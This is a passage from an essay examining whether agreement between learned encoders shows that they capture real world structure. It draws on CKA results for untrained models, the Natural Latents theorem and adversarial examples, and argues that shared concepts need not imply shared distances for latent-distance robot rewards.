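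Representations can be similar without training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. A study of what the learning algorithm adds to the goal should therefore include encoders with random weights. If these agree with each other as much as the trained encoders do, the trained encoders' agreement is not evidence that training has found the right notion of similarity.

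*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that agreement between models may come from spurious correlations and does not settle what their representations are about. If the robot's arm is on the left in every recorded image of an upright cup, all encoders might give these images similar latents. The encoders' agreement would not show whether the latents represent the cup, the arm or the combination.

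### Shared concepts without shared distances

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a related claim about concepts. According to Wentworth, the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts usually fits into a short summary, and many kinds of minds should converge on roughly the same summaries. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of a vast number of molecules.

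Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this in *Natural Latents*. Two agents make the same predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. In each agent's model, the two parts must be independent once the latent is known. The first agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whichever latent the second uses, if and only if either part alone is enough to work out the first agent's latent. The colour of a bicycle nearly meets this condition, because almost any small patch of the frame reveals it. The theorem also has an approximate version.

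This guarantees that one agent can translate the other's latent, but not that the two agree on distances. Suppose one agent's latent is a number from 0 to 4 and the other's is its square, so each determines the other exactly. If the goal is at 2 in the first agent's latent, a state at 3.5 is nearer to it than a state at 0 (distances of 1.5 and 2). In the second agent's latent, the goal is at 4 and the same states are at 12.25 and 0, so the state at 0 is nearer (distances of 8.25 and 4).

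*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learning systems often converge but doubts that this reveals the structure of the world. It compares this convergence to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. Such agreement can break down under optimization. Image classifiers and people agree about ordinary photographs, but a small, optimized change to a photograph of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster while people still see an apple. Encoders might likewise agree on recorded frames but disagree on the states that a planner finds by searching for high reward, so the share should include such states.

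One reply to the essay is that the important pressures, to predict well and use few resources, are nearly universal. *An Ontology of Representations* is more sceptical and argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. For a robot, the camera and the training recordings would be part of that filter.

In another exchange under the essay, a reader pointed out that colours that form a tight cluster when described by red, green and blue often do not when described by hue, saturation and lightness, so whether things are close depends on the choice of space. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory uses information and needs no such choice. A latent-distance reward does need one, because even if every capable encoder learned the concept of an upright cup, the encoders could still differ in how many centimetres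 of position error count as much as a given tilt.
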